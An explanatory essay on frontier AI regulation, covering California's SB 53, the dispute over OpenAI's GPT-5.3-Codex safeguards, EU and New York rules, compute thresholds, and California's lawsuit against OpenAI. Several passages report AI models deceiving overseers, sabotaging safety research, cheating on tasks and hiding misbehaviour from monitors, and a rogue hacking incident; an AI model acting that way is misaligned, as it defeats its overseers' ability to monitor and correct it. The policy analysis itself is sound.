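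California's SB 53 uses two numerical thresholds to determine which companies it covers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a framework.

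A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no threshold itself and doesn't require the company's thresholds to be numerical.

By the time the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A large developer that copied xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 would now be breaking the law. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models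 internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

The rule on changes is weaker. A company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification, so it can change a rule before explaining why. If SB 53 had applied when Anthropic narrowed its footnote about insiders on 14 May 2025, and the change had counted as material, Anthropic would have had until 13 June to publish it, which was 22 days after it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic actually published the change the same day, so the law requires less than the company was already doing.

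The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million for each one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. To put that in proportion, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion:

revenue per hour = $16.8 billion / (92 days × 24 hours) ≈ $7.6 million

The largest fine for a single violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so one careless release might lead to several fines. But a company is likely to worry more about bad publicity and having to hand over its records.

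### Protection for employees

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to investigate reports of a breach. SB 53 also lets employees report a breach outside the company and gives them protection that the company can't withdraw. An employee whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer has violated the law, and breaking its own framework is a violation. The developer can't forbid this by contract or punish the employee for it.

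If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

These protections are narrow. The testers who thought GPT-4o was too flattering probably wouldn't have qualified, because they worked on the chatbot's tone, and flattery isn't a catastrophic risk under the law. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53.

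### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to comply had its first public test within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards concern misalignment, such as a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research.

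The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections "against misalignment" that meet the High standard before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI. That column contains no other condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that such a model could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

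OpenAI answers that the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards column. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that it didn't think this model had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

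The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because readers would look for OpenAI's obligations in the column that lists them. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since it explains why the company mentioned autonomy at all. A second table in the framework doesn't settle the matter. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. But OpenAI could argue that this entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy, and the table lists the report only as a "potential response".

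Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its conclusion depends on expert judgement and proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security firm.

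The choice of reading mattered in practice because OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use took place after the fact and wouldn't be adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI used proxy results to avoid a requirement in its own text, which comes close to an override.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty over the release is publicly known. In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. In September the Midas Project made further allegations, which Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) summarises from a report in Fortune. The Midas Project found no such risk levels in the system cards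 for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denied any breach. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories. If OpenAI never assigned the levels, it may have broken its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the cards, it may have broken the duty to summarise its results. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, if either did.

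### Do binding promises become vaguer?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A delay like Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 would count as a failure to comply with the company's own framework and could lead to a fine, while a company that had promised only to test "regularly" would not risk a fine for a similar delay.

The evidence that companies have reacted this way is mixed. xAI kept both of its pass marks in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, then removed them six months after the law took effect. Anthropic replaced several firm conditions with public goals in February 2026, but it had been loosening its rules since 2024. No public evidence connects either company's change to the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is evidence against such a reaction, because a company that wanted to stay vague wouldn't have introduced numbered risk levels.

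Frameworks were also vague before anyone could enforce them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025) examined what that framework permits rather than what it claims, and concluded that stronger measures than industry self-regulation are needed to reduce AI risks effectively.

Two features of SB 53 weaken the incentive to leave measurable limits out of a framework. A judge has to match the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a company that runs a test three days late should pay little. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A promise to "take safety seriously" is almost impossible to break, but a company that repeats it while ignoring its own test results might still mislead people. Lawmakers could go further by requiring every framework to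 contain certain measurable limits, so that no company could gain by leaving them out.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union comes closer to requiring measurable limits. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

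Under the Code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each major risk, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. The company must also allow a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by its criteria. The four risks the Code singles out are also the four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI probably had European law in mind when it wrote the framework.

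A developer in Europe still chooses where to put its tiers and could put them too high, but a European regulator can object to that choice. California's attorney general can ask whether a company followed its framework, but has little basis in SB 53 for arguing that the framework was too lax.

The AI Act's fines for these developers are also much larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year:

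maximum fine = 3% × (4 × $16.8 billion) ≈ $2.0 billion

That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works much like SB 53. The table compares the three.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, subject to the regulator's objections |
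| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Illinois's SB 315 adds another kind of check by requiring audits from 2028. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors who could inspect test logs and regrade answers might catch a company that had turned a failing score into a pass, but those who only confirm that a framework exists and that reports came out on time would add little to what the public can already see.

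Congress may replace the state laws before the Illinois audits begin. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers would write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois rules under federal law, according to the office of one of the lawmakers behind the wider package. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

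Both parties support compulsory frameworks, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states may act sooner, partly because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

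### 10^25 or 10^26 operations

The computing threshold is the number that decides whether a developer has any duties at all. A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risks, while California wouldn't count it as a frontier model. Later training can make it one, because SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 in later training would total 1.1 × 10^26 and cross California's threshold. Computing power used to reason before answering doesn't count toward the total, although it can make a model much more capable.

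The gap between the thresholds also shrinks over time. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, the time until developers need only a tenth as much computing power for the same ability is:

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

In roughly two years, a developer could therefore use about 10^25 operations to match a model that is just over California's threshold today. The threshold would still cover the leading companies, because they keep using more computing power. It would miss companies a couple of years behind, even if those companies' models had become as dangerous as the ones that first worried lawmakers. The California legislature acknowledged that such companies might one day warrant a further law.

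The disagreement over where to set the threshold became more pressing in Washington after the elections of November 2026. A bill from Democrats who want to pause advanced AI would use the lower figure. It would freeze all training and modification of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece opposed to the bill. The bill had not had a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would instead base a developer's obligations on what its systems can do.

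A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute is easier to defend when crossing it means writing a risk assessment, as in Europe, than when it means stopping work. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time on the assessment, whereas a requirement to stop would end the whole project. Basing the duties on a model's capabilities would avoid many of these mistakes, but it would bring into law the disputes about tests and proxies that make capability thresholds hard to apply.

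California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can usually tell in advance whether they will cross a computing threshold, but they rarely publish how much computing power they use, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

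### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, relying at least partly on older law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and is seeking $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change its business practices and give up any profits from them.

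SB 53 may not fit the attack well, because it defines most critical safety incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The older law has no such threshold. It also applies to loosely worded promises, because Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI missed a particular number. He argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive as a whole, because the company knew that its models cheated on tasks and hid their misbehaviour from monitors.

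In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". He has yet to prove this allegation that operating targets outweighed safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

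The case could produce evidence that outsiders have never had, whatever the court decides. The state had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Unlike an embedded evaluator, the state can use a subpoena to compel a company to hand over the drafts, test logs and meeting notes that would show why it made a decision.

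### What investors can enforce

By protecting investors from false statements, securities law can make a developer more candid about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in its registration filing, without proving that it meant to deceive them. A later law shields many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to be careful when it told investors that it expected future models to double its rate of progress.

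That declaration is the best evidence that securities law adds something to voluntary commitments, because Anthropic put it in the prospectus before announcing it separately. The October version had also disclosed a training delay of more than a month.

But companies have more reason to put warnings than promises in a prospectus. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Each warning makes it harder for an investor to claim later that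 the company misled them, but none commits Anthropic to holding back a model.

On slowing down, thezvi read the October filing as Anthropic telling investors that it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, without waiting for rivals, Amodei announced a longer training delay and a 14-day waiting period. The filing evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from doing more than it had told investors to expect.

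Investors also have different interests from the public. If a company broke a safety promise and its shares rose, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over. They might also object to a costly delay that the public would welcome. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that its abilities could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

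### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

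The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor or evaluator and to make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The published terms contain no capability threshold, pass mark or deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also don't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have met its commitments.

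The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The signatories wrote that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, and that turning the steps into law later may make sense, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

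Parts of the accord could become binding in California without a new law. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on best practices, and SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The attorney general could seek a fine against a company that wrote the accord's outside audit or board committee into that framework and then failed to follow through.
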